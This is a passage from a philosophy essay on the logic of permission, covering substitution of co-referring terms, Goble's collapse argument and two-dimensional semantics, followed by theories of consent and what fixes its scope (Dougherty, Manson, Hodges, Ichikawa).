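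Their formal result covers permission too, because they define permission from obligation in the usual way. If Ben may borrow the bicycle, and the bicycle is the one with serial number 4071, then he may borrow the one with serial number 4071. He also keeps the permission when someone calls him "the boy next door". His permission is about what he does with a bicycle, so it doesn't depend on how either of them is described. Belief is different, because "Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent can fly" is a claim about how things look to Lois, so it matters how she thinks of Clark.

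Parent and Pichler credit Paul McNamara with an apparent counterexample. Suppose Jose is the Pope because he rigged the election, but Cardinal Joey got the most votes. Then Joey ought to be the Pope. Since Jose is the Pope, it follows by substitution that Joey ought to be Jose, which is absurd.

The reply is that "the Pope" is used in two different ways here. The philosopher David Kaplan observed that speakers sometimes use a description just to refer to someone, much as they would use a name. "The Pope" works like this in "Jose is the Pope", at least for the purposes of the argument. But "Joey ought to be the Pope" is about an office that Joey ought to hold, and "the Pope" doesn't refer to anyone in that sentence.

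This explanation can't be given for just any counterexample, because we can test it by replacing "the Pope" with "the man who is actually Pope". It still seems true that the man who is actually Pope ought to bless the pregnant woman, but it isn't true that Joey ought to be the man who is actually Pope, since that man is Jose. So the premise about Joey was true only because "the Pope" didn't refer to a particular person.

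Substitution is harder to assess when a permission comes with a job. Pichler and Parent, in *Perspectival obligation and extensionality in an alethic-deontic setting*, had earlier inferred from "The Pope ought to live a life of exceptional sanctity" that Jose ought to live such a life. A referee objected that the inference looks doubtful if Jose ought not to be the Pope. Similarly, if a club's treasurer may sign cheques, and Tom is the treasurer because he rigged the vote, it is not obvious that Tom may sign cheques. In response to the referee, Pichler and Parent considered allowing substitution only where the identity is itself permitted, so that we could replace "the treasurer" with "Tom" only if Tom may be the treasurer.

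They later decided that the example was misleading because it is a general statement about Popes, not about one man. The statement about the treasurer seems to be general too. "The treasurer may sign cheques" means something like "Anyone who properly holds the office of treasurer may sign cheques". Nothing follows about Tom until we know whether he properly holds the office, and that isn't a question about exchanging terms.

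### Goble's collapse

Lou Goble showed, in a series of papers from 1973 to *'Ought' and extensionality* (1996), that adding substitution to an ordinary deontic logic makes a statement obligatory exactly when it is true.

Parent and Pichler's version of the proof works for any sentence $A$ and any term $t$. Let $A$ be "Ben crashes the bicycle" and $t$ be "Ana". The symbol $\Box$ means "it is settled that", and $\iota x$ means "the $x$ such that".

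1. $A$. Suppose that Ben crashes the bicycle.
2. $\Box \exists y (y = t)$. Suppose it is settled that Ana exists.
3. $t = \iota x (x = t \wedge A)$. Ana is the one and only $x$ such that $x$ is Ana and Ben crashes the bicycle. This follows from line 1 by ordinary logic.
4. $O \exists y (y = t)$. It is obligatory that Ana exists. This follows from line 2, because this logic counts whatever is settled as obligatory.
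5. $O \exists y (y = \iota x (x = t \wedge A))$. It is obligatory that there is such a thing as the $x$ that is Ana and such that Ben crashes the bicycle. Here we have used line 3 to substitute the long description for "Ana".
6. $OA$. There can only be such a thing if Ben crashes the bicycle. So, by inheritance, it is obligatory that he crashes it.

The description in line 3 is odd, since the part about Ben has nothing to do with $x$, but it is well formed. It fits Ana if Ben crashes the bicycle and nobody if he doesn't.

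We can now show that whatever is obligatory happens. Suppose that Ben is obliged to return the bicycle and doesn't. Since everything true is obligatory, he is also obliged not to return it. But obligations don't conflict in this logic, so if Ben is obliged to return the bicycle, he does.

Goble's original proof needs only the assumption that something is obligatory, so the notion of what is settled isn't essential. Pichler (2022), in *Extensionality of obligations in Åqvist's system F*, carries out the derivation axiom by axiom in a logic of conditional obligation. That logic ranks worlds from better to worse, and $B$ is obligatory given $A$ if $B$ is true in all the best worlds where $A$ is true. Its conclusion is that every truth is obligatory under any condition.

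These proofs are about obligation. The following adaptation to permission is shorter, and it doesn't rely on any connection between permission and obligation:

1. $A$. Suppose that Ben crashes the bicycle.
2. $P \exists y (y = t)$. Suppose it is permitted that Ana exists.
3. $t = \iota x (x = t \wedge A)$, as before.
4. $P \exists y (y = \iota x (x = t \wedge A))$, by substitution.
5. $PA$, by upward closure.

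So everything that happens is permitted, and nobody has ever broken a rule.

The same mistake is possible in plain English. Ben may borrow Ana's bicycle, which turns out to be the bicycle that he crashes. So, by substitution, Ben may borrow the bicycle that he crashes. Borrowing the bicycle that he crashes entails crashing a bicycle so, by upward closure, he may crash a bicycle. We therefore can't accept both principles without restrictions.

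Giving up upward closure is not enough if we keep replacement of logical equivalents. "There is such a thing as the $x$ that is Ana and such that Ben crashes the bicycle" is logically equivalent to "Ana exists and Ben crashes the bicycle". Replacement alone takes us from line 4 to the conclusion that it is permitted that Ana exists and Ben crashes the bicycle, which is just as bad. Governatori and Rotolo's logic, for example, drops upward closure for strong permission but keeps replacement, so anyone who added names, descriptions and substitution to it would have to deal with Goble's argument too.

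Limiting substitution to permitted identities doesn't help much either. Suppose that Ben rings the bell, and that he is permitted but not obliged to do so. Let $A$ be "Ben rings the bell". The identity in line 3 is then permitted, because it holds in any ideal world where Ana exists and Ben rings the bell. The proof for obligation still works, and we conclude that Ben was obliged to ring it.

### Fixing the description in the actual world

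"Ben may borrow the bicycle that he crashes" has a true reading, on which there is a certain bicycle that Ben in fact crashes, and he may borrow it. This reading doesn't imply that he may crash anything, because the crash only identifies the bicycle. Parent and Pichler develop Goble's own solution by building this reading into the semantics.

Their semantics is two-dimensional, like Fusco's, but here the world we treat as actual fixes what names and descriptions refer to. We write

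$$v \models^w A$$

if $A$ is true at $v$ when its terms refer to whatever they refer to at $w$. Then $PA$ is true at $w$ if $v \models^w A$ for at least one of the best worlds $v$. We look at the ideal world to see what happens there, but take our descriptions from the actual one.

We need only two worlds to check this against the proof. Ben crashes the bicycle in the actual world, $w$, and brings it back undamaged in a better world, $v$. Ana exists in both.

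- Lines 1 and 2 are true. Ben crashes the bicycle in $w$, and Ana exists in the ideal world $v$.
- Line 3 is true, because in $w$ the long description picks out Ana.
- Line 4 is true. The description still refers to Ana when we look at $v$, and Ana exists there.
- Line 5 is false, since Ben doesn't crash the bicycle in $v$.

So upward closure is the step that fails. Substitution is valid, because two terms that refer to the same thing in $w$ make the same contribution wherever we evaluate them.

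Upward closure still holds in a restricted form. It lets us infer $PB$ from $PA$ if and only if "if $A$, then $B$" remains valid when we replace every name and description in it with a variable. "If Ben borrows the bicycle that he crashes, then Ben crashes a bicycle" becomes "If $x$ borrows $y$, then $x$ crashes a bicycle", which is not valid, so closure doesn't apply. The Ross inference passes the test because "If $x$ borrows $y$, then $x$ borrows $y$ or sells $y$" is valid. The restriction therefore doesn't solve the earlier puzzles.

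The same restriction applies to replacing a sentence with a logically equivalent one. The sentence about the peculiar $x$ is logically equivalent to "Ana exists and Ben crashes the bicycle", but in the example only the first is permitted. Fusco's account similarly limits the laws of "or".

The semantics also explains some sentences that look contradictory. If Jose is the Pope and ought not to be, then by substitution the Pope ought not to be Pope. Standard deontic logic, extended in the simplest way to cover descriptions, would require an ideal world whose Pope is not Pope. The two-dimensional account requires only that the man who is Pope in the actual world is not Pope in the ideal world. Similarly, if the club's treasurer may stop being treasurer, the person who now holds the post may leave it, but nobody may be both treasurer and not treasurer at once.

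This semantics can misrepresent what a speaker means by a description. Suppose Ana announces that the winner of Saturday's race may keep the pump, and Ben wins by pushing Carla off her bicycle. Ana meant that whoever wins fairly may keep it, but in this semantics the description refers to the actual winner, so her sentence is about Ben. To express what she meant, we have to replace the description with a predicate and a condition, as in "Anyone who wins fairly may keep the pump." "Joey ought to be the Pope" needs the same treatment.

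Another cost of substitution is that it makes obligations and permissions depend on accidental facts. Pichler describes a crowded dinner table where the guest in the corner can't get out unless the neighbour on the right stands up. The neighbour therefore ought to stand up if the guest in the corner does. If the guest in the corner is Bea and the neighbour is Igor, then Igor ought to stand up if Bea does. With a different seating plan, he would have no such duty. Åqvist's original system includes the principle that whatever is obligatory is necessarily obligatory, and we have to drop it if we allow substitution. Parent and Pichler suggest that this may be good news, which seems right.

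They also want necessity to be opaque. There are eight planets. It has always been the case that eight is eight, but not that the number of planets is eight, because astronomers counted nine until they reclassified Pluto in 2006. Besides fitting ordinary usage, this opacity helps block the collapse. If necessity were transparent and closure unrestricted, the collapse would follow even if obligation were opaque, because we could make the substitution in line 2, while still talking about what is settled, and only then move on to what is obligatory.

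Parent and Pichler have shown that their axioms are sound, meaning that the axioms prove only formulas that are valid in the semantics. It is not yet known whether the axioms prove every valid formula.

### The price of giving up substitution

Someone who values upward closure could keep it and say that permission is opaque. Diehl and Mount (2023) point out in *The Metaphysics of Opacity* that the rule of substitution is part of every classical first-order and second-order logic with an identity sign, so this would be a large change. In *Classical Opacity*, Caie, Goodman and Lederman (2019) use the example of the planet Venus, which is called both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". The ancients knew that Hesperus was visible at night but apparently did not know that Phosphorus was. Caie and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that substitution really does fail here, and work out what else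 must be given up.

Their results carry over to permission. Suppose Ana's bicycle, the only thing in the shed, has two names, "Rosa" and "4071", and Ben may borrow Rosa but not 4071.

If we keep the usual rules for "some" and "every", then Rosa has a property that 4071 lacks, namely that Ben may borrow it, though they are the same thing. We then have to give up Leibniz's Law, the principle that identical things have the same properties. Counting goes wrong as well. There is something in the shed that Ben may borrow and something in the shed that he may not, so we would normally conclude that the shed contains at least two things.

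We could keep Leibniz's Law by denying that "is something Ben may borrow" stands for a property, but then we could no longer generalise about what Rosa is like from the fact that Ben may borrow her. Caie and colleagues think that the same move for belief amounts to denying that there is a relation of believing, which they consider too much to give up. For permission, the move would mean denying that there is such a thing as being permitted, which is no more attractive.

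Other philosophers have wanted to keep the generalisation that, for any $x$ and $y$, if $x$ is $y$, then whatever is true of $x$ is true of $y$. If names can still fail to be interchangeable, this leads to claims that are hard even to understand. For instance, it leads to the claim either that Rosa exists and Ben may borrow Rosa, but there is nothing that Ben may borrow, or that 4071 exists and Ben may not borrow 4071, but there is nothing that he may not borrow. Caie and colleagues conclude that if there is opacity, it is best to keep the classical rules for "some" and "every" and give up Leibniz's Law.

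Opacity may be worth accepting for belief, despite its drawbacks, because it is so natural to say that Lois Lane doesn't believe that Clark Kent can fly. There is no comparably strong example for permission. The case of Joey can be explained well without opacity, and upward closure, which we would be accepting opacity to protect, has plenty of other problems.

Gottlob Frege treated belief differently, proposing that a name inside a belief report refers to a way of thinking about its usual bearer. "Clark Kent" and "Superman" then don't refer to the same thing there, so their failure to be interchangeable doesn't violate the rule. Goodman and Lederman argue that this strategy doesn't preserve the rule for proper names, while Pickel and Rabern (2020), in *Frege and saving substitution*, argue that it does. Either way, the strategy doesn't suit permission very well, because Ben has permission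 to borrow a bicycle, not a way of thinking about one.

All of these costs, however, come from refusing to exchange *names*, and Goble's argument exchanges a name for a description. Bertrand Russell held that descriptions aren't names at all. On his theory, "the bicycle that Ben crashes" is a way of saying that exactly one bicycle is such that Ben crashes it, and this can go either outside or inside the permission:

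- Exactly one bicycle is such that Ben crashes it, and he may borrow it.
- It is permitted that exactly one bicycle is such that Ben crashes it, and that he borrows it.

The first reading is true but doesn't imply that a crash is permitted. The second would imply this, but it doesn't follow from what we know about Ben and the bicycle. The argument works only if we use the first reading when we substitute and the second when we apply upward closure. So a follower of Russell can keep upward closure in full, and can exchange names freely as long as descriptions don't count as names.

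This is very close to the two-dimensional account, which in effect always puts the description outside the permission. An abstraction operator can also do this by turning a sentence into a predicate, such as "is a thing that Ben may borrow". The name of the thing then stands outside the permission, where we can exchange it for another name of the same thing. *Geach's Deontic Quantifier* (Lokhorst 1999) uses such an operator to answer Peter Geach, who had objected to analysing "we ought to pay" as "it ought to be the case that we pay". The paper shows that a standard deontic logic with quantifiers and abstraction can represent what Geach wanted.

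### One act, several descriptions

Donald Davidson described a man who comes home and flips a switch. He thereby turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar outside. Davidson thought the man did only one thing, which we can describe in four ways. Elizabeth Anscombe had taken a similar view in *Intention* (1957) about a man who moves his arm up and down, operates a pump, fills a house's water tank and poisons the people inside.

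If the flipping and the alerting are the same act, and permission is transparent, then the alerting is permitted whenever the flipping is. Pichler suggests that an obligation shouldn't depend on how we describe an act, any more than on how we describe a person or an object. Alvin Goldman denied that they are the same act, partly because the man alerts the burglar *by* flipping the switch but doesn't flip the switch by alerting the burglar. On his view there are two acts, so we can't infer by substitution that one is permitted because the other is.

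Permissions usually concern kinds of act, though. Suppose Ana tells Ben on Monday that he may turn on the hall light when he brings the bicycle back on Tuesday. On Monday there is no particular act for her to permit, so she permits a kind of act, turning on the hall light. Most people who turn on a light alert nobody, and one can alert a burglar by shouting. So even if Davidson is right that Ben's turning on the light on Tuesday is the same act as his alerting a burglar, the two kinds of act are different, and turning on the light doesn't entail alerting anyone.

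Whether Ana's permission covers Ben's particular act depends on how strong the permission is. On the weak reading it need not cover the act, since turning on the light in full view of a burglar could be one of the unacceptable ways of turning it on. On the open reading it does, so if the act is also an act of alerting the burglar, that particular act of alerting is acceptable. But Ben still has no open permission to alert burglars, because that would also cover phoning the burglar with a warning.

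Prohibitions also apply to kinds of act, and a prohibition on a kind covers every act of that kind. Suppose the police are waiting outside and have ordered everyone in the street not to alert the burglar. Ben's act then belongs to a kind that Ana permitted and also to a kind that the police have forbidden. It is unacceptable, because an act is acceptable only if it belongs to no forbidden kind. Ben may have an excuse if he didn't know about the burglar. Anscombe emphasised that someone can do a thing intentionally under one description and not under another, and this surely affects how much we blame Ben, but his act still belongs to the forbidden kind.

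People who agree with Goldman can reach the same verdict without identifying any acts. With the burglar watching the window, it is settled that if Ben turns on the light, he alerts the burglar. Weak permission is upward closed for whatever is settled in this way, provided that we count only worlds still open to Ben as ideal. So if he may turn on the light now, he may alert the burglar, and if he may not alert the burglar, he may not turn on the light. If he could draw the curtains first, nothing of the sort follows. For this purpose it matters more which facts are beyond Ben's control than how many acts he performs. (In truthmaker semantics one would also have to decide whether the burglar's noticing is part of the state of turning on the light.)

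Sometimes it helps to talk about particular acts anyway. James Forrester's paradox of gentle murder begins with the claims that Smith ought not to murder Jones, that if he does, he ought to murder him gently, and that he does murder him. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering Jones. By inheritance, then, Smith ought to murder Jones. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested in 1985 that the second claim is really about a particular act. As Pichler writes it,

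$$\exists x M(x) \rightarrow \exists x (M(x) \wedge OG(x))$$

where $M(x)$ means that $x$ is a murder of Jones by Smith, and $G(x)$ means that $x$ is gentle. If there is a murder, then there is an act that is a murder and that ought to be gentle. Because "is a murder" stands outside the "ought", inheritance can't turn it into something Smith ought to do.

Sinnott-Armstrong's solution requires us to make sense of the same act in different worlds. Smith doesn't murder Jones in any ideal world, so if his act is gentle there, it must be something other than a murder, perhaps a pat on the shoulder. Some people will doubt that a murder could have been a pat on the shoulder, and they will have trouble with this solution.

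The burglar's case is easier, since Ben could quite plausibly have flipped the switch in just the same way with nobody outside. Suppose he does so in some ideal world. Then this very act is permitted, and since it in fact alerts the burglar, the act by which Ben alerts the burglar is permitted. But the act alerts nobody in the ideal world, so Ben has permission to alert the burglar only in the sense in which he has permission to borrow the bicycle he crashes.

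But Ana granted her permission in particular words, and she may have had reasons for choosing them. If someone else had got her to say yes by calling himself Ben, it would be less clear that he could appeal to the fact that a person has the same permissions however we describe him.

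## How does consent create a permission, and what fixes its scope?

Until Ana agrees to let Ben take her bicycle, he has a duty to her not to take it. Her consent ends that duty. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave lawyers a vocabulary for such changes in the 1910s. In his terms, Ana has a claim against Ben that he not take the bicycle, which means that Ben has a duty to her not to take it. Someone without such a duty has a privilege, and a power is an ability to change who has which claims, duties and privileges. When Ana consents, she uses a power to turn Ben's duty into a privilege.

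A person can release others from a duty without consenting. If Ana leaves her bicycle across a fire exit, anyone may move it, but she hasn't consented to that. Joseph Raz's 1981 definition, quoted in Hodges's *Consent and Concepts* (2020), excludes this case. On this definition, people consent by behaving in some way while believing that the behaviour will change someone else's normative situation, that it will do so because they believe this, and that observers will understand it that way. Hodges objects that someone who promises to pay you ten dollars believes all this too. The definition therefore also has to specify that consent releases another person from a duty, whereas a promise puts the promiser under one.

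According to David Owens, we have the power to consent because we have "normative interests", which are interests in controlling whether an act wrongs us, as distinct from whether it happens. Ana might want to lend Ben the bicycle as a gesture of friendship and not care whether he ever rides it. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, accepts this but thinks Owens leaves out other interests. People also consent because they want the act done, as when they let a neighbour in to water the plants. And the recipient has an interest in knowing what the consent covers, so as not to do wrong by accident.

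Renzo points out that taking a car with the owner's consent may still be wrong all things considered, for example if it leaves the owner's family stranded. So Ana's consent establishes only that Ben may borrow the bicycle as far as her claims are concerned. It doesn't establish $PA$ as standard deontic logic understands it, which would mean that he can borrow the bicycle without breaking any obligation to anyone.

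### Attitude, act, report and permission

People use the word "consent" loosely for several things:

- an attitude, such as Ana's private decision not to object to Ben's borrowing the bicycle;
- an act, such as her saying "You may borrow my bicycle";
- a report, such as her sister's remark that "Ana consented to Ben's borrowing the bicycle";
- the resulting permission, which is that Ben no longer has a duty to Ana to leave the bicycle alone.

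Philosophers disagree about whether the attitude is enough to produce the permission. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent just is the attitude. Renzo, whose own view is more complicated, imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. Unable to reach him, the father mentally waives his claim to the money, and can later honestly tell the police that it wasn't theft. Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, gives an example suggesting that the attitude is not enough. A woman has privately decided to let a suitor kiss her hand, but tells him "No, you may not" because a richer suitor is watching. If he kisses it anyway, he surely wrongs her.

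An act of consent can also fail to produce a permission. Hodges describes two flatmates who have agreed that no visitor may come in unless both consent. If only one has consented, the visitor does not yet have permission to come in.

A report of Ana's consent describes something she did, whereas the permission is a fact about what Ben owes her. This difference matters for closure. If we read the permission weakly, the Ross inference holds for it, but it would be odd to say that Ana consented to Ben's borrowing the bicycle or selling it, because selling never came up. Substitution of co-referring terms could likewise hold for the permission but fail for the report. Someone might deny that Ana consented to Ben's borrowing "number 4071" if she has never seen the serial number.

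One could close the gap by stipulating that "Ana consented to $A$" means that her act made $A$ permissible. Reports of consent would then support the same inferences as the corresponding permissions, but we would need another word for what Ana agreed to.

### Hurtig's challenge

In *Consent and Normativity*, Hurtig argues that consent never makes an impermissible act permissible. He rejects the thesis that valid consent changes the balance of reasons, so that someone has decisive reason not to do something before another person consents to it, but not afterwards. Most theorists say that consent is valid only if the person giving it is competent, knows the relevant facts and acts voluntarily.

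Suppose someone agrees to a large facial tattoo that will be expensive, painful, ugly and permanent, and will please him only briefly. The reasons against it are decisive. If he doesn't know this, he lacks relevant knowledge. If he does know it and agrees anyway, he is weak-willed, and so, Hurtig thinks, not competent. Either way his consent is invalid. The same reasoning applies to any act that there is decisive reason against, so nobody can validly consent to such an act, even though those are the only acts whose status consent was supposed to change.

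Hurtig also questions whether a refusal can itself count against an act. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion that would save his life. If he has a reason to refuse, that reason already counts against the transfusion, and his refusal adds nothing. If he has no reason, it is hard to see how refusing could create one. Hurtig does accept that we have excellent reason to have legal and social institutions that require consent, because they protect people from each other's mistakes and selfishness.

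The tattoo argument relies on a demanding idea of competence. Competence is an ability, and a single lapse doesn't show that someone lacks it, just as good spellers sometimes misspell a word. Hurtig answers that we count depression and drunkenness as undermining competence because they tend to make people irrational. But they do so by impairing the ability to decide, and someone can make an unwise decision with that ability intact.

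Renzo's account of what consent changes suggests a deeper reply. If consent only releases someone from a duty to the person who gives it, the balance of reasons need not favour the act. The tattooist may still have decisive reason to refuse the job. If he goes ahead, he does something foolish and perhaps unkind, but because the man consented, it isn't assault, as tattooing him in his sleep would have been.

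The bicycle case also shows that consent can sometimes determine whether an act is permissible. Suppose Ben needs the bicycle, Ana doesn't, and the only objection to his taking it is that it is hers and she hasn't agreed. If Ana agrees, she isn't being irrational or ignorant, and her agreement removes the objection. The objection came from her ownership, not from her earlier silence alone. Hurtig allows that the absence of consent may be an "enabling condition" for other reasons against an act. That is nearly enough for a defender of consent, because removing an enabling condition removes the reason.

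### Intentions and background norms

Ana told Ben, "You may borrow my bicycle." Ben wants to ride it to the coast, thirty miles away, but neither of them has mentioned the coast. Does her consent cover the trip?

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, defines the scope of consent as the range of actions that a person permits by consenting. The book first considers the Permissive Intention Principle, on which an act is within the scope of Ana's consent if and only if she intends to release Ben from his duty not to do it and has no conflicting intention. The chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* supports this account by appeal to autonomy, since controlling whether you consent has little value unless you also control what you consent to. The chapter treats such an intention as dividing the possible interactions between two people into those the consenter means to permit and the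 rest.

So if Ana means to let Ben ride wherever he likes, he may go to the coast, but if she privately means him to stay in town, he may not. May he go if she hasn't thought about the coast at all?

In *The Scope of Consent*, a short survey with the same title as Dougherty's book, Manson shows that intentions alone can't settle such cases. A patient lets a clinician take blood, and the clinician uses a syringe made in Scotland. The patient didn't know where it was made, so she can't have intended to permit the use of a Scottish one. Every act has countless features like this, so if consent covered only the features the consenter had in mind, it would never permit anything.

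Manson therefore distinguishes the content of an act of consent from its normative scope. The content is what the act is meant to permit, which we can state as "So-and-so may do such-and-such". The normative scope is the set of acts that the consent actually makes permissible. If someone signs away a prize motorbike under threat of death, the content is that the robber may take the motorbike, but the scope is empty. In the syringe case, the scope includes an act with a feature that the content doesn't mention. As Manson puts it, the patient permitted an act that was done with a Scottish syringe, but she did not *agree* to a Scottish syringe.

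Manson rejects the suggestion that whether an unknown fact undermines consent depends on whether knowing it would have changed the decision. For example, a woman consents to casual sex with a man who takes it as the start of a relationship and pesters her for weeks. She would have refused had she known, but her ignorance doesn't void her consent.

His own explanation relies on background norms. There is a norm against piercing people's skin without their consent, but none against using things made in Scotland. The patient must know about, and intend to permit, the kind of act that would otherwise breach her rights. This gives a limited form of the strengthening inference, in which consent automatically covers details that no norm concerns. Governatori and Rotolo's guarded free choice principle has a similar effect. The patient can still make such a detail matter. If she says she has a phobia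 of Scottish things and the syringe must come from elsewhere, the clinician may not use a Scottish one.

So it makes no difference which tie Ben wears on the bicycle. Whether he may ride it to the coast is harder to settle, because using Ana's bicycle anywhere requires her consent, and the norm against using other people's things doesn't determine how much use she has allowed. Manson answers that consent, like all communication, relies on shared background knowledge. Someone who asks a shopkeeper for five red apples needn't add that they shouldn't be rotten, but ought to say so if they want something unusual. If lending a bicycle normally includes day trips, Ana should mention that her loan doesn't.

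Suppose she could easily have mentioned it but kept quiet. If consent is an attitude, Ben wrongs her by riding to the coast, though he may be blameless. If consent is a public act, he doesn't wrong her. Manson's survey leaves this open.

### What the evidence supports

Dougherty agrees with Ben, and rejects even the weaker claim that consent covers an act *only if* the consenter intends to permit it. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates the objection with a host who tells a friend, "Please, bring your dog!", thinking the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. The friend may surely bring the Labrador, even if the host privately meant to exclude Labradors. Likewise, if Ana says yes to the coast only because she wrongly believes that the bicycle has no wheels, Ben still seems to have her consent.

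Woodard finds some such cases unclear. Someone who thinks intentions are necessary for consent can say that there was no consent, but that the borrower is not to blame for believing there was.

Another possibility is that consent covers whatever the consenter successfully communicates. On this view, Ben can tell what he may do, but if Ana leaves him a note, he has no permission until he reads it. Dougherty finds that implausible. Bromwich (2023) defends it in *The Scope of Consent*, a review of the book. If the note falls behind a shelf, Ben has no good reason to think that he may take the bicycle, so he can't use the note to justify taking it.

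Dougherty's own view starts from the same idea, that consent matters because the person who receives it can cite it to justify an act to the person who gave it. It leads to the Due Diligence Principle. An act by $Y$ is within the scope of $X$'s consent at a time $t$ if and only if:

1. $X$ consents at $t$, or consented earlier and hasn't taken it back.
2. The *available* reliable evidence at $t$ gives enough support to the interpretation that $X$ means the consent to apply to that act.
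3. The *enhanced* reliable evidence at $t$ gives enough support to it too.

Evidence is reliable if both people must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. Woodard takes available evidence to include evidence that $Y$ hasn't noticed but could. Enhanced evidence includes whatever $Y$ would learn by carrying out any duty to investigate. All of this evidence may come from conventions, the conversation and what $Y$ knows about $X$. How much evidence is needed to support an interpretation depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

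If Ben has often taken the bicycle on long rides and Ana has never minded, the trip to the coast is covered, even if this time she secretly meant him to stay in town. If the bicycle is a delicate antique that she rides only to the shops, he ought to ask first. Until he has better evidence, the trip isn't covered, even if she would be delighted for him to go.

Both reviewers doubt that the principle gives enough guidance. Bromwich notes that we have to rely on intuition to judge what people must reasonably accept, how much investigation is adequate and when the stakes are high. Woodard also sees a mismatch in Dougherty's theory. It holds that nobody can consent by accident, since consent requires deliberate behaviour, and yet that the scope of consent can include things the consenter never meant to allow.

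### The patient and the biopsy

Dougherty discusses a patient who agrees to a procedure in faltering English, so the doctor can't be sure what the patient means to agree to. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, takes the procedure to be a biopsy and supposes that the patient wants it. Obviously the doctor should check before cutting, but why is checking required if the patient wants the biopsy?

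The natural explanation is that the doctor doesn't yet know whether the patient consented and needs to find out. But on the Due Diligence Principle, the doctor already knows that the consent doesn't cover a biopsy, because the available evidence doesn't sufficiently support the interpretation that the patient meant one. Suppose the doctor then learns enough about how the patient talks and which medical terms the patient knows to establish that the patient did mean a biopsy, all without speaking to the patient again. The consent now covers a biopsy, though the patient has done nothing further. Ichikawa finds this very strange, since investigating should only reveal whether there was consent.

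On Ichikawa's alternative, the patient consented to the biopsy from the start, and the doctor has a separate, secondary duty to check that they did. A doctor who goes ahead without checking treats the patient with too little care but doesn't commit an assault. Similarly, if a lorry drowns out half of Ana's reply but she said "Yes, take it to the coast", Ben has her permission. He should still ask her to repeat it, and if he goes ahead without asking, he is careless with her rights but doesn't violate them.

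Dougherty could answer part of this by appealing to the word "available". If the patient's medical vocabulary is recorded in notes on the doctor's desk, that evidence may have been available before the doctor read it, in which case reading it changes nothing. This answer doesn't help when the doctor has to go out and find the evidence, which is when a duty to investigate matters most.

Ichikawa also points out that the principle implies that ordinary medical treatment can be assault. Suppose a surgeon with a foreign degree works in a place where some people don't want foreign-trained doctors. Unless the surgeon has evidence about a patient's views, the principle implies that the operation falls outside that patient's consent, even if the patient has no such prejudice. One might reply that a patient can't reasonably expect a surgeon to take the possibility of such an objection into account,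 but this reply again relies on the notion of reasonableness.

The objection seems right to me about the biopsy, but it doesn't save the Permissive Intention Principle. Ichikawa's alternative requires only some fact, independent of the doctor's research, about what the patient agreed to. That fact could be what the patient's words meant in that setting just as well as a private intention.

### Consent against alternatives

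Hodges thinks that consent relates a person to a situation and a set of alternatives, which the other accounts mostly leave in the background. "Ana consented to Ben's borrowing the bicycle" is incomplete until we know the alternatives, just as "John prefers Thai food" is incomplete until we know what he prefers it to. The alternatives usually come from the conversation, and they may differ from the ones the speaker has in mind.

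Hodges offers a simple model of how this could fix scope. When Ana consents to $X$ rather than the alternatives $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, she gives up her right to object to a range of situations by communicating that she intends to give it up. A situation is in the range if it is sufficiently similar to $X$, and more similar to $X$ than to any of the alternatives. Someone who consents to being driven from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to New York can still object to going via Seattle, but probably not to a breakdown in New Haven, even though the car then never reaches New York.

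Suppose Ben asks Ana whether he can borrow the bicycle or should catch the bus, and she agrees to let him borrow it. Here the alternative to borrowing it is catching the bus. Cycling to the coast is more like borrowing the bicycle than like catching a bus, so her consent plausibly covers it. Suppose instead that they were discussing whether he should ride only in town or go further, and she said "You may borrow it for town". Then riding to the coast was one of the alternatives, and her consent excludes it.

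Selling the bicycle is more like borrowing it than catching the bus is, at least in that Ben takes the bicycle away. To exclude selling from the scope, we have to say either that it isn't *sufficiently* similar to borrowing or that not selling was a tacit part of the arrangement. Hodges raises the same difficulty about a massage, which is more like a caress than like being left alone, and suggests both kinds of answer. Hodges calls the model illustrative and doesn't say what makes situations similar, so much of the scope still depends on the conventions and shared knowledge that Manson and Dougherty describe.

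The account does explain why reports of consent can seem to conflict. A cancer patient agrees to painful radiation therapy when his doctor offers only that or no treatment, and later learns that an equally effective and much less painful operation was available. He might have said before learning this that he consented to radiation, and afterwards that he didn't. On Hodges's view both answers can be true, because he consented to radiation rather than nothing, but not to radiation rather than surgery. But the doctor either had a duty not to give him radiation or didn't, and we can't decide which without saying which set of alternatives counts.

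## Does consent to an act extend to what the act entails?

If Ana agrees that Ben may ride her bicycle to the coast, it sounds right to say that she has agreed to his riding it. In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) suggest, as an approximation, that someone has consented to an act if she has consented to a more specific way of doing it. This rule explains why Ana's agreement covers the riding.

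In their example, visitors ask whether they may come in to inspect your windows, and you agree. You have consented to their coming in, because coming in to inspect the windows is a way of coming in. If they return in the middle of the night and walk in without knocking, that is also a way of coming in, but you never consented to it. So consent to a specific act extends to the general act it entails, but consent to a general act does not extend to every specific way of doing it.

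It follows that you can consent to something and then have it happen without your consent. For example, you consented to the visitors' coming in, but when they came in at midnight, they did so without your consent. The apparent contradiction disappears once we distinguish kinds of act from particular acts. Let $S$ be the set of possible acts that Ana's consent covers.

- Ana consented to $A$ if at least one way of doing $A$ is in $S$.
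- A particular act happened with Ana's consent if that very act is in $S$.

Tilton and Ichikawa don't define consent this way, but these definitions imply their results. If some way of riding to the coast is in $S$, then some way of riding is in $S$, because it is the same one. Nothing follows about any other way of riding. Weak permission has the same structure, with ideal worlds in place of $S$.

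Hodges describes a policeman, Tom, who suspects that a student, Alice, is selling drugs from her apartment but can't get a warrant. He tells her that someone may have planted a bomb there. She says "I consent to a search", and he finds drugs. Tom can truthfully report that she consented to a search, since searching for a bomb is a way of searching. But the report doesn't help him, because the search he carried out isn't in $S$.

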